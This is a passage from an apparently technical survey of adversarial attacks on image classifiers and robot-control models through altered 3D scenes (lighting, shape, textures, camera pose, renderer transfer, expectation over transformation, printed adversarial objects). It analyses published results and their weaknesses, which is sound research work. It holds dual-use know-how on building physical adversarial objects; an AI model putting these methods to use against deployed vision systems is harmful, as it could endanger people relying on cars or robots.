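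Repainting the object could reproduce many of these pictures because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, changing one pixel is equivalent to changing the surface's own colour at the point seen through that pixel. An attacker who can repaint an object point by point therefore has nearly as much freedom as a pixel attacker, at least from one viewpoint. Zeng and colleagues' scene attacks did not allow this, because the learned renderer's parameters had no separate colour for each point, and in Blender the attacker could change only one colour for the whole object.

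### Three pixels under one light

A very small example shows why a shared parameter is a clumsy tool. Take a picture with three pixels, all lit by a single lamp of strength L. Their brightnesses are

p₁ = 0.4L, p₂ = 0.2L, p₃ = 0.6L

The classifier gives the right label as long as its margin, the lead of the right label over the wrong one, is above zero:

margin = 10p₁ − 5p₂ − 4p₃ − 0.5

At L = 1 the margin is 4 − 1 − 2.4 − 0.5 = 0.1. If the attacker controls only the lamp, the margin is 0.6L − 0.5, which reaches zero when L is 0.833. The lamp must become 16.7% dimmer, and the third pixel, which changes most, drops by 0.1.

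An attacker who controls the pixels lowers the first pixel and raises the other two. If each changes by 0.0053, the margin falls by (10 + 5 + 4) × 0.0053, or about 0.1, which is enough to fool the classifier. The largest pixel change is 19 times smaller than with the lamp.

The lamp is so ineffective because its effects on the margin partly cancel. Dimming it lowers the first pixel by 0.067, which reduces the margin by 0.667. It also lowers the second and third pixels, which count against the right label, so the margin rises by 0.167 and 0.4. The net reduction is only 0.1.

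Sometimes changing the lamp can't change the label at all. If the last term of the margin were +0.1 instead of −0.5, the margin would be 0.6L + 0.1, which stays above zero even in complete darkness. Unconstrained pixel changes of 0.037 would still be enough to change the label. Adding one scene parameter can also make the scene attack much easier. In the original example, an attacker who could repaint the surface behind the first pixel would only have to darken it from 0.4 to 0.39.

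In a real picture, one lamp affects thousands of pixels. Some of the resulting changes help the attacker and others hurt, so their combined effect is usually much smaller than if the same amount of change moved every pixel in the best direction. This cancellation is much less of a problem with surface normals, because each affects only a small area.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how much freedom a pixel attack needs. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, but let each attack change only a random selection of the n pixel values. Success depended almost entirely on one combination of the number of values d that the attack could change and the allowed size ε:

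- ε × d/n, if ε limits the largest change to any value;
- ε × √(d/n), if ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (they tested this too).

An attacker who controls a tenth of the pixel values needs ten times the ε under the first limit and about three times under the second. Success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. The paper derives the same rule from a simple linear model like the one in the lamp example.

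Perceptibility is a Euclidean measure, so the second rule is the relevant comparison for Zeng and colleagues' results. A normal map has two numbers per pixel and the picture has three, so the rule predicts that the attacker needs changes about 1.2 times as large. The observed ratio was about 1.9. For 14 parameters and the 150,528 values that ResNet-50 receives, the rule predicts changes about 100 times as large, which would be impossible to hide. These are rough estimates because a renderer's parameters are not a random selection of directions. Specific directions can work better than random ones, as Godfrey and colleagues note, or much worse, as the lamp shows.

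### Dents and paint that almost always work

Xiao and colleagues also accept that a renderer limits the attacker because pixels cannot change independently, but their results show that this can matter little. They used 3D models from seven categories (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, chair, dining table and sofa), each in a single plain colour so that a network had to recognise it by shape. For each category they kept 72 combinations of camera and lighting, discarding any view that either DenseNet or Inception-v3 misclassified. They then tried to make each network classify every image as each of the other six categories, which gave 3,024 targeted attacks per network for each kind of change.

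| Change | Network | Success, average over targets | Success, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | DenseNet | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Shape | Inception-v3 | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Surface colour | DenseNet | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Surface colour | Inception-v3 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A targeted attack is normally harder than an untargeted one, so comparing the percentages directly understates the contrast with the 3% to 30% for light and material. These figures apply to the renderer and view used in the search, and success falls when either changes.

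To check that people still recognised the objects, Xiao and colleagues recruited 49 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A participant saw an altered object for two seconds and then chose between its true category and the attacker's target. Each picture went to five people. The participants chose the true category in 99.29% of 3,820 trials. (The paper's numbers do not quite fit together. It gives a maximum of 50 trials per person, and 49 people could then have completed only 2,450.)

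The study is good evidence that the altered aeroplanes still looked like aeroplanes, so the classifier's answers were real mistakes. It does not establish that the changes were invisible, because someone choosing between "aeroplane" and "bicycle" will answer correctly even if the wings are visibly lumpy. The authors describe the changes as barely noticeable, but testing that would require asking people to tell altered objects from unaltered ones.

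The number of free parameters explains much of the difference from the earlier results. Xiao and colleagues could move every vertex or recolour every triangle, and they had resampled their 3D models to make the triangles denser. Each of these parameters affects only a small patch of the picture, so little of its effect cancels out. In the lighting attacks of Liu and colleagues, misleading scenes were also harder to find with three daylight parameters than with 147 lighting coefficients.

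*Tex3D* (2026) also succeeds using textures with many adjustable points, although it attacks models that control robots, not image classifiers. It applies the textures to objects in front of the robots. Like Phute et al., it combines two renderers, so that the images come from a realistic simulator and gradients are still available. The robots failed at their tasks about 87% of the time under every defence tested.

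The attacks also had different limits. Zeng and colleagues allowed 120 small steps and capped pixel changes. Xiao and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 iterations, set no cap on pixel changes, and penalised only roughness, so broad, smooth dents incurred almost no penalty. For surface colour, they report an average change of 0.011 to 0.013 per triangle, calculated with a formula like the one for p. That is about twice the p of the pixel attacks on AlexNet and ResNet-34 and somewhat less than the p of the combined scene attacks. The comparison is loose because the colour figure averages over triangles, including those on the hidden side, while p averages over pixels. The shape changes have no comparable figure because Xiao and colleagues measure them only by roughness.

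The choice of objects and networks probably also favoured Xiao and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues trained their networks on renderings similar to the ones they attacked, and chose the pictures the networks were most confident about. A confident classifier usually has a large margin, which barely hinders a pixel attack but can prevent a change of light from succeeding, as in the version of the lamp example that stays correct in the dark. Xiao and colleagues attacked DenseNet and Inception-v3, which were trained on ImageNet photographs, where plain single-coloured objects are unusual. They required only that the networks' answers be correct before the attack, not confident. The margins were therefore probably smaller, although neither paper reports them.

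No experiment separates these three explanations. Separating them would require running the same attack on the same objects and networks, changing only the number of parameters or the limit.

Having few parameters is not always an obstacle, however. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, trained networks on about half a million renderings of ShapeNet objects from 11 categories. Ten numbers described the camera and eleven described each of up to four lights. Starting from correctly classified pictures, they searched nearby for errors with an evolution strategy, which needs no gradients. It tries random variations and concentrates on the region where the best ones lie.

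Changing only the camera fooled a ResNet-18 in 71% of cases, with an average movement of 1.83% of the camera's range. Changing only the lights fooled it in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. Other CNNs in the study were fooled in 45% to 58% of cases by camera changes and 25% to 40% by lighting changes. Three transformers, a different type of image network, were fooled more often, in at least 85% of cases by camera changes and at least 51% by lighting changes.

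Madan and colleagues set no limit on pixel changes. They only required the camera and lights to stay within the ranges used in training, so the picture could change as much as a small camera movement changes it. Their networks were also less reliable from the start. ResNet-18 classified 75% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and its errors had no clear pattern across camera positions, so a search from a correct view has a good chance of finding an error close by. Zeng and colleagues had networks of similar accuracy but started from the networks' most confident answers.

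### Measuring the size of a scene change

The comparison between scene attacks and pixel attacks depends on what counts as a small change. Scene parameters come in different units, so Zeng and colleagues measure every change by how much it alters the image's pixels. This puts changes to lamps, materials and rotations on the same scale as pixel attacks.

But on this scale, the smallest pixel change that fools the network can never be larger than the smallest scene change that does, if both searches are perfect, because a pixel attack could produce any picture that a scene attack produces. The choice of measure therefore determines the direction of the gap, and the experiments measure only how wide it is in particular cases.

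Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what people notice when an object moves. Suppose a plain yellow bus 100 pixels tall stands in front of a grey wall, in a picture of 448×448 pixels, and shifts sideways by one pixel. At the two ends of the bus, 200 pixels switch between yellow and grey. If the length of that colour change is 0.5, p is about 0.016, nearly three times as much as the pixel attacks on AlexNet needed, yet a viewer would hardly notice the shift. The loss in the Blender attacks also penalised pixel changes, which steered the search away from these small movements and may account for some of the failures.

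Rendering is continuous, so a small enough change to the scene makes only a small change to the picture. Zeng and colleagues also argue from continuity that small pixel changes guarantee small changes to the scene, but this does not follow. For example, halving the reflectance of a matt bus and doubling the light falling on it leaves the pixels of the bus exactly the same, although the scene is very different.

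Liu and colleagues propose limiting the scene parameters themselves to a permitted set they call a *parametric norm-ball*. Their tests let each lighting coefficient change by at most 0.1, or each vertex move by at most 0.002 along any axis. Within these limits, optimised changes fooled the classifier more often than random ones. They argue mainly that pixel limits allow pictures no camera would take and exclude large everyday changes, such as the sun going behind a cloud. A defence built for pixel limits may therefore protect only against unrealistic pictures.

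They support this by comparing the two kinds of attack at the same pixel distance, defined as the change in the most-changed pixel, which is 0.12, 0.53 or 0.82 of the full range. In their examples, the pictures with altered light or shape look more realistic than those with altered pixels. The comparison somewhat favours the scene attacks, because this distance reflects only the largest change. A new shadow-like patch on one side of an object may reach 0.82 in a few places, while a pixel attack can move nearly every pixel that far. The comparison still shows that two pictures at the same pixel distance from the original can look very different to a person.

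The weakness of parametric limits is that their units aren't comparable, a problem Zeng and colleagues raised. There is no basis for treating a change of 0.1 in a lighting coefficient as equivalent to a length of 0.002, so we can't use the two limits to determine whether a classifier is easier to fool through light or shape. The length also depends on the units in which the 3D model is stored. For a bus 12 metres long, 0.002 is 2.4 cm if one unit is the length of the bus, and 2 mm if one unit is a metre.

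Even within one kind of parameter, the same limit can allow very different changes. A movement of 0.002 tilts a small triangle much more than a large one, so Liu and colleagues effectively loosen the limit when they subdivide a shape. A change of 0.1 to the uniform light affects the whole object, but the same change to the finest pattern of light hardly shows on a matte surface.

Madan and colleagues divide each distance by the parameter's range in the training data, which removes the units and gives 1.83% for the camera and 6.52% for the lights. These percentages depend on the ranges the experimenters chose. They placed the camera between 0.5 and 8 units from the object, and if they had allowed up to 16 units, the same movement would have given a percentage about half as large. The percentages also don't measure how noticeable a change is, so a change of 2% of a camera's range could be more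 or less noticeable than one of 6% of a lamp's.

A limit on how much the altered picture can differ from the original makes sense when the viewer has both and can compare them. Someone who walks past a dented bus has no undented original beside it, so they would notice the attack only if the bus itself looked odd. A suitable test would show people altered and unaltered objects one at a time and ask whether anything looks wrong.

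## Does an attack survive a new viewpoint, new lighting or a different renderer?

An attack usually keeps working only under the kinds of change that the attacker included in the search. An ordinary pixel attack includes none, and an unnoticeable change can undo it. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a post on OpenAI's website, showed a picture of a cat that Inception-v3 labelled a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the more probable label again.

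Inception-v3 takes pictures 299 pixels wide, so a zoom of 1.002 moves the outermost pixels by about 0.3 of a pixel and those near the centre hardly at all. Enlarging the picture blends neighbouring pixels, and near the edge it mixes roughly 70% of one with 30% of the next. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the cat looks the same. But an adversarial change can alternate from one pixel to the next, and blending +ε with −ε in those proportions leaves only 0.4ε. This probably explains why the attack failed, though such a small zoom could undo it only if the wrong label was barely ahead.

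Athalye was replying to a claim, made a week earlier, that self-driving cars would be hard to trick because they capture images at many scales and angles. The cat picture supports that claim for ordinary attacks. But when Athalye computed the attack over many randomly rescaled copies of the picture, he got a single image that fooled the network at every scale he wanted.

### Averaging over viewpoints

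Athalye and colleagues developed this idea into a general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations that the attack should withstand, such as rotations or changes of brightness. Write x for the original picture or texture, x′ for the altered one, y for the target label and P(y | image) for the probability that the network gives it. EOT then looks for the x′ that maximises

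E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where E stands for the average over transformations t drawn at random from T. The first term rewards a high probability for the target label. The second penalises visible change, and λ sets its weight. The distance d compares colours on a scale (LAB) where equal distances look about equally different to people. EOT measures d after the transformation because people see the rendered turtle, not the flat texture file.

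The logarithm favours textures that work moderately well from every view over textures that work almost perfectly from only one. A texture that gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from each of two other views has an average log probability of −3.07. A texture that gives 0.5 from all three views scores −0.69, which is much better.

For a 3D object, t renders the texture on the object in a random pose. Once the pose is fixed, every pixel is a weighted sum of points on the texture plus a constant:

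t(x) = Mx + b

The matrix M records which texture points appear in each pixel, and b holds the background. Ordinary renderers already compute this correspondence, so Athalye and colleagues only had to modify one to output it. The gradient with respect to the texture follows directly from M. They sampled poses at random instead of optimising them, so they needed no gradient for the pose and avoided the problem of moving outlines. Each step averaged the loss over 40 poses. Because rendering was slow, up to 32 of these could be reused from the previous step.

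### Rendered and printed objects

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on ten 3D models, including a barrel, a turtle, a sofa and a taxi. They chose 20 random target labels for each object and computed a texture for each label against Inception-v3, giving 200 textures. The objects could appear at any angle against a background of any plain colour, with the camera 2.5 to 3 units away.

Each textured object was then rendered in 100 newly sampled poses. On average, Inception-v3 gave the target label in 83.4% of the poses and the true label in 1.1%. With the original textures, it gave the target label in 0.01% and the true label in only 68.8%, since classifiers often fail on unaltered objects in odd poses. So nearly a third of the wrong labels would have occurred without the attack, but almost none of the target labels would have. The attack's success rate varied widely between textures, with a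 standard deviation of 21.7 points and a long tail of textures that worked much less often.

Printing and photographing an object introduces further changes, including printer colour errors, camera noise and room lighting. Athalye and colleagues added rough versions of all three to T. For example, brightness could vary from half to double. They printed a turtle and a baseball in colour and photographed each 100 times from different sides.

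| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target "rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target "espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception-v3 labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. This is strong evidence that such objects can exist, but it comes from two objects and one network. The photographer chose the viewpoints by walking around the objects, so the percentages don't describe a defined range of angles. Many of the misses were labels similar to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle".

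The lighting part of T only brightens, darkens or tints the whole picture. It does not simulate moving a lamp, which would change the shading on the shell. Athalye and colleagues show three photographs of the turtle under very different lighting, all classified as "rifle". This result is encouraging, but three photographs are a very small test.

A wider T generally requires a larger change to the object. By Athalye and colleagues' measure, the rendered objects needed about 100 times as much change per pixel as flat pictures that only had to withstand moderate rotation, rescaling, noise and changes of brightness. Some of the alterations are visible. EOT gives no guarantee outside T. The camera distance varied by only a fifth, so the results provide little evidence about a turtle on the far side of a room.

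### Light, shape and paint from a new angle

EOT samples new viewpoints throughout the search. Liu and colleagues instead collected 500 random views of a shape, all of which a ResNet classified correctly. They computed attacks on one or five views fixed in advance, then checked how far the attacks carried over to the rest.

| Views used in the attack | Lighting changed: views fooled | Shape changed: views fooled |
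|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 64.2% | 3.6% |

(The paper's table describes these as results on unseen views, while its text says the test covered all the views. Including five attacked views out of 500 could add at most one percentage point, which is negligible for lighting but not for shape.)

One likely reason for the gap is that changing a lighting coefficient alters the shading on every side of the object, including surfaces that were not visible to any camera during the search. A vertex, however, receives a gradient only if the surface around it is visible to at least one camera. If all five cameras face the front of the bus, the back keeps its original shape and the bus looks ordinary from behind.

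The number of parameters probably matters too. The lighting attack adjusts 147 numbers and the shape attack more than 30,000. With that many parameters and only five pictures to fit, the search can find small details that work in those pictures but no others. Having more parameters makes it easier to fool a network from one view, but may also make the attack less likely to work from other views.

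The lighting attack may also have changed the picture more than the other attack did, and a very dark scene is hard to recognise from any angle. Liu and colleagues did not match the two attacks by how much they changed the picture, so their table doesn't distinguish this explanation from the other two.

An attacker can also project patterns of light, as in *VIPA* (2026). *VIPA* tests its patterns from viewpoints not used to compute them, but only from the front half of the surroundings, because the projector shines from one side. The smooth all-round lighting of Liu and colleagues does not have this limit.

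Shape attacks did much better in experiments by Xiao and colleagues. They computed each attack on 5, 10 or 15 views from different angles around the object, then tested it on 20 new views from the same range of angles. The figures are for targeted attacks.

| Views used in the attack | Range of 15° | Range of 35° | Range of 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

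If the views are evenly spread, 15 views over 15 degrees are about one degree apart, so every test view is close to one that the attack already handles. Over 60 degrees, they are about four degrees apart. Spacing doesn't explain the whole difference, because five views over 15 degrees are about three degrees apart and have a success rate of 67%, compared with 48% for 15 views over 60 degrees. Over the wider range, a single shape also has to work from more varied directions, and even 60 degrees is only a sixth of a full turn.

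The narrow ranges are probably the main reason these rates are so far above the 3.6% of Liu and colleagues, whose 500 random views may have covered much more of the object. The search methods may matter too. Xiao and colleagues' smoothness penalty leaves broader dents, which should look more alike from neighbouring angles than fine roughness does. Their searches are also much longer, and a search that stops as soon as the label flips leaves little margin for a change of view.

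The textures of Athalye and colleagues reached 83.4% over all rotations, again with targeted attacks. The comparison with shape attacks is unfair, so it doesn't show that textures are more robust. A texture search uses at least eight new poses in every step, so 100 steps cover about 800 poses, while the largest shape experiment used 15.

The argument for paint is stronger when the lighting changes. Suppose raising one corner of a triangle on the roof of a matt bus tilts the triangle by 3 degrees. A matt surface's brightness is proportional to the cosine of the angle between its normal and the light. If the light arrives at 60 degrees to the normal, tilting the triangle 3 degrees further away makes it about 9% darker, but if the light comes from straight above, the same tilt makes it only about 0.1% darker. Moving the lamp can therefore almost remove the tilt's effect on the picture, while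 a patch of paint that is 9% darker than its surroundings stays 9% darker under both lamps.

### The same shape in another renderer

A change of renderer can alter the shading throughout an image. Xiao and colleagues tested this by re-rendering the shapes from their single-view attacks in Mitsuba, keeping the same camera, lights and classifiers. Mitsuba is a photorealistic renderer that can model shadows and light bouncing between surfaces, which their differentiable renderer leaves out.

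DenseNet still mislabeled 59.8% of the shapes redrawn in Mitsuba, and Inception-v3 mislabeled 60.9%. Nearly all of these attacks had produced the attacker's exact target label in the original renderer, but they rarely did so in Mitsuba. This would be expected if the new shading moves each picture some distance in the network's input space, because a picture can easily leave the region of the target label without returning to the region of the correct one.

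The untargeted rate depended strongly on the label the shape was meant to produce. For Inception-v3, it was 83.3% for shapes aimed at "bicycle" and 32.1% for shapes aimed at "chair". For DenseNet, the range was narrower, from 37.1% for "chair" to 70.3% for "dining table".

Both networks classified the unaltered shapes correctly in the differentiable renderer, but they may misclassify some of them in Mitsuba, whose pictures look different. Xiao and colleagues do not compare the 60% with this base error rate, so it is unclear how much of the 60% comes from the attack.

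In a more realistic case, the attacker doesn't know where the camera and the lights are. Xiao and colleagues propose estimating these positions first. The attacker needs the 3D model of the object, one picture of it from the photorealistic renderer, a mask of the object's pixels in that picture, and full access to the classifier. The procedure has four steps.

1. The attacker adjusts the camera in the differentiable renderer until the object's outline matches the mask. Lighting doesn't affect the outline, so the attacker can ignore it at this stage.
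2. With that camera fixed, the attacker adjusts five directional lights and one uniform light until the object's pixels match those in the picture as closely as possible.
3. The attacker computes an adversarial shape with these estimates, varying the camera and the lights slightly at random during the search. This is EOT over a small range, and it allows for errors in the first two steps.
4. The attacker puts the new shape into the original scene, draws it with the photorealistic renderer and checks the label.

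The lighting estimate cannot be exact, because light in the photorealistic scene bounces off nearby objects and varies from place to place, while the differentiable renderer uses the same lights everywhere. Xiao and colleagues still made a classifier label an airliner as a hammerhead shark in an outdoor scene. In an indoor scene, an altered model of a rabbit made an object detector miss a chair. They give one example of each and no success rate, so how often the procedure works is unknown.

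### From a simple renderer to a game engine

Textures also lose part of their effect when the renderer changes, although Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, report that their attack, TT3D, adapts well to several renderers. Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021) test this in more detail in *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*. They computed textures with PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer, and moved them to SAILenv, a virtual environment that runs on the Unity3D game engine. Unity3D models how metallic and how smooth each surface is, while PyTorch3D, in this experiment, used only the surface colour and a much simpler model of light.

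Meloni and colleagues used ten household objects, each seen from 60 views at a fixed distance. The light stayed in front of the object, and the background was black or white, whichever gave the better accuracy before the attack. They measured the accuracy drop, the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes:

accuracy drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Both accuracies come from the same renderer, so this measure, unlike the Mitsuba figures, accounts for the network's errors on unaltered objects. The limit ε in the table is the largest change allowed to any pixel of the rendered picture, on a scale from 0 to 1.

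| Network | Renderer | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | PyTorch3D | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Inception-v3 | Unity3D | 31% | 38% | 38% |
| MobileNetV2 | PyTorch3D | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| MobileNetV2 | Unity3D | 59% | 63% | 64% |

The attacks on Inception-v3 lost more than half their effect in Unity3D, and those on MobileNetV2, a smaller CNN, lost about a third. (The MobileNetV2 averages leave out one object in PyTorch3D and two in Unity3D, because the network did not recognise them before the attack.) Allowing ten times as much change to the textures hardly helped, so the attacks seem to weaken in Unity3D mainly because the textures are fitted to a different renderer.

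The averages combine very different results for individual objects. Inception-v3's accuracy on one object fell to zero in Unity3D at every value of ε, while another object became slightly easier to recognise after the attack. Meloni and colleagues note that their conversion between the two renderers works best in neutral light and for surfaces that reflect little, so differences in material may explain part of this variation.

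Meloni and colleagues also used Unity3D to make the attack less conspicuous. Unity3D can't supply a gradient for the texture, but it can render the unaltered object, and the classifier's gradient then shows which pixels of that image affect the label most. They changed only the parts of the texture that appear in those pixels. This left much more of the texture untouched but weakened the attack, and a stricter selection weakened it further.

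### Searching with the realistic renderer

Another solution is to use the realistic renderer during the search. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, designed UNDREAM to do this. They point out that researchers often compute a flat adversarial patch outside the simulator and insert it afterwards. The simulator's lighting and materials then change how the patch looks, and it may stop working.

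UNDREAM keeps two copies of the scene. Unreal Engine 5, a photorealistic game engine, draws the pictures that the network receives, and UNDREAM computes how the loss would change with each pixel. It passes these rates of change to a matching scene in Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer, which converts them into a gradient for the texture. UNDREAM then updates the texture, puts it back on the object in Unreal Engine and draws the next picture. The gradient is approximate, because Mitsuba does not reproduce every effect in Unreal Engine. But each step starts from the realistic picture, so the search can correct for differences between the renderers that would ruin a texture moved to Unreal Engine only after it was finished.

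Phute and colleagues attacked DETR, a network that combines a ResNet-50 with a transformer. On their test scenes, classification accuracy fell from 100% to 33.0% when each colour value could change by up to 50 on the 0–255 scale, and to 9.5% when there was no effective limit. Even the limit of 50 is about three times the largest change that Kurakin and colleagues considered inconspicuous. Phute and colleagues give no matching figures for textures computed outside the simulator, so the benefit of using the realistic renderer is unmeasured.

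These results also don't settle whether an attack survives a new viewpoint. Phute and colleagues observe that the search significantly changes only the parts of a texture visible to the camera. On a sphere, the altered patch ends roughly where the camera's view ended. A camera on the other side would capture the original surface, as with the shape attacks computed from a few views.

*Tex3D* measures more directly how much a mismatch between renderers weakens an attack. It tests robot-control models, not image classifiers. These models take a camera picture and a written instruction and output movements of a robot arm, so a failed task is a different kind of error from a wrong label. As with a classifier, however, an altered texture has to affect the network through a rendered picture. The simulator draws the background, and a differentiable renderer draws the object with the same position,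 camera and lighting.

With both renderers aligned, the robot failed at 88.1% of its tasks under attack. The failure rate was 76.8% when lighting was not aligned and 65.8% when position and camera were not aligned. OpenVLA, the model tested, fails at 24.1% of the tasks even with no attack, so the position and camera mismatch removed about a third of the attack's added effect. As a control, which the Mitsuba test lacked, the two renderers together also drew unaltered objects, and failures increased by at most 1.2 percentage points.

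*Tex3D* also compares textures that cover an object with flat adversarial patches. In simulation, the patch was the stronger attack under the original conditions, causing failure every time, but it caused failure only 67.4% of the time after the camera angle changed and 63.4% after objects rotated. The textures caused failure between 80.8% and 88.1% of the time under changes of camera angle, rotation and position.

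On a real robot arm, with objects shifted from their expected positions, the textures caused failure in about 67% of trials. Flat patches caused failure in 41% to 51% of trials, or 50% to 57% when computed with EOT. The patches may have remained less effective even with EOT because a flat patch has only one useful side. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), another study of robot-control models, reports that its adversarial objects lost little of their effect in brighter or dimmer light or against new backgrounds. They also kept working when two side-by-side cameras replaced the single camera on the robot's wrist.

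## How often do classifiers fail on familiar objects in unusual poses?

A classifier can fail on an object whose shape and surface are unaltered because the object is at an odd angle. Alcorn and colleagues tested Inception-v3 on 30 textured 3D objects, mostly vehicles and things seen on streets. They chose the 30 from about 100 3D models, keeping those that looked most realistic and that the network recognised confidently in common views.

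The ordinary views showed each object upright at three distances, turned through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Inception-v3 was correct in 83.23% of these views, slightly better than on ImageNet photographs. The random poses allowed any rotation around all three axes and any position that kept the object's centre in the picture. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of these poses.

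Lighting barely changed the result. Accuracy for the median object varied by at most 2.29 percentage points between bright, medium and dark settings, which is far smaller than the fall from 83% but nearly as large as the accuracy that remained.

The wrong answers were very diverse. Across the 30 objects, random poses produced 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Even among wrong answers to which the network assigned a probability of at least 0.7, a typical object received 240 different labels. The network was usually less confident when it was wrong, with a median probability of 0.21 compared with 0.41 for correct answers, so a system could reject some of the errors as uncertain. However, Alcorn and colleagues argue that a self-driving car can't just reject an unknown object coming towards it.

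The two tests differ in distance as well as rotation. In the ordinary views the camera was 4, 6 or 8 units from the object, while the random poses were spread evenly over a depth of 28 units. If both tests used the same scale, at least 70% of the random poses were farther away than the farthest ordinary view. Correct answers were also concentrated at positions close to the camera, so some of the failures probably happened because the object was small in the picture.

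### How small a movement is enough

Alcorn and colleagues also measured how far an object has to move before the label changes. For each object they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. They then changed one of the six pose parameters at a time, trying 100 random new values and leaving the other five fixed.

| What changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
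|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the object's size in the picture |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81% | 9.17° |

For the last column, Alcorn and colleagues recorded the smallest sampled change from each starting pose that caused an error. They took the median over each object's starting poses, then the median over objects. If the nearest errors for three starting poses of a bus were 3, 8 and 40 degrees away, the bus would get a value of 8 degrees. Tilting it by 8 degrees from the third pose might not cause an error, and a larger tilt can also bring the correct label back.

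The true minimum may be smaller than these numbers, because a hundred random angles around a circle are 3.6 degrees apart on average and the sampling can miss errors closer to the starting pose. But the starting poses came from the random sample, where even correct answers often had low probabilities, so many may have been barely recognisable to the network. A bus seen from an ordinary angle probably tolerates more movement.

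A later experiment supports this. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rotated objects 10 degrees from their upright poses. Five newer image networks still identified them correctly 91% to 100% of the time. But their test was easier because the networks only had to choose between two labels.

### Adversarial or merely unusual?

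Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake. A misclassified random pose does not meet this definition because it was not designed to cause one, but Alcorn and colleagues still call such poses adversarial.

If Inception-v3 already misclassifies objects in about 97% of random poses, an untargeted attack over the same range of poses can raise the error rate by at most about 3 percentage points. The network is bad at recognizing objects in unusual poses, and an attacker would need very little skill to exploit this. Searching for a pose is more useful when the attacker wants a particular wrong label or must keep the pose close to an ordinary one.

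Some of the random poses are also unfair tests. A distant bus seen from below may be indistinguishable from a lorry. The labels cause difficulty too, because the 30 objects include a minibus, a minivan, a police van and a moving van, and only one label counts as correct for each. Alcorn and colleagues describe many misclassified pictures as recognisable to people, but the 97% figure covers every pose, recognisable or not. They concede that assigning an arbitrary pose to one of the object classes is an "ill-posed task".

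*Strike (with) a Pose* defends its tests by arguing that unusual poses do occur on real roads and that its renders behave like photographs. Its supplementary materials compare 56 photographs with renders of matching objects in the same poses and against the same backgrounds. Inception-v3 gave both pictures the same top label in 71.43% of the pairs.

They also collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each object, and posed their 3D models to match. Inception-v3 misclassified 98.3% of the renders when the photograph looked unlike ImageNet's pictures, but classified about 45% correctly when the photograph looked like a typical ImageNet picture. They take this to mean that their 3D models are easier to recognise than the real objects.

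The photographs and videos show that such failures also happen outside computer graphics. In the videos, the network recognised a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from normal angles but misclassified them from strange ones. The 98.3% is weaker evidence than it seems, because Inception-v3 misclassifies about 97% of random poses anyway. Alcorn and colleagues also chose the photographs because they had been misclassified, so they can't be used to estimate how often classifiers fail on unusual views in practice.

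People have much less trouble with rotation than classifiers do. Ollikka and colleagues showed 12 people objects in random orientations, about half of them chosen because a strong network had misclassified them. With unlimited time and two labels to choose from, the participants were correct 98.9% of the time and took about two seconds on average. When other participants saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, accuracy on rotated objects fell to 69.8%. So rotation alone rarely makes an object unrecognisable, though people seem to need extra time to identify it.

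### Searching for harmful viewpoints

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, separated the effect of a search from the effect of unusual views. They fitted a neural radiance field to each of 100 3D models. The search adjusted six camera parameters, three for rotation and three for position. The camera could circle the object completely, but it started 4 units away and could move by at most 1 unit along any axis. Dong and colleagues set these limits to keep the objects recognisable to people.

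The search looks for a whole distribution of harmful viewpoints p(v), where v stands for the six camera parameters. It maximises

E[ L(f(r(v)), y) ] + λ H(p)

E is the average over viewpoints drawn from p. L is the classifier's loss for the true label y, and it is high when the classifier is wrong. H is the *entropy* of p, which increases as the viewpoints spread out, and λ is its weight. Without the entropy term, the search would tend to settle on a single viewpoint, which a photographer would have trouble matching exactly. In tests on ResNet-50, setting λ to 0.01 increased the standard deviation of the yaw angle from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees.

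At each step, Dong and colleagues' search draws 50 viewpoints from the current distribution, renders them, and shifts the distribution towards those with the highest loss. It ends after 100 steps and needs only black-box access. They did not use the radiance field's gradients because computing them for one 400×400-pixel image would take more than 300 GB of graphics memory.

They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a transformer. The table gives error rates when the camera could both rotate and move.

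| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Views used to fit the radiance field | 19.28% | 20.72% |
| Random viewpoints within the limits | 53.98% | 47.52% |
| Viewpoints drawn from the optimised distribution | 88.79% | 82.14% |
| Centre of the optimised distribution | 98% | 92% |
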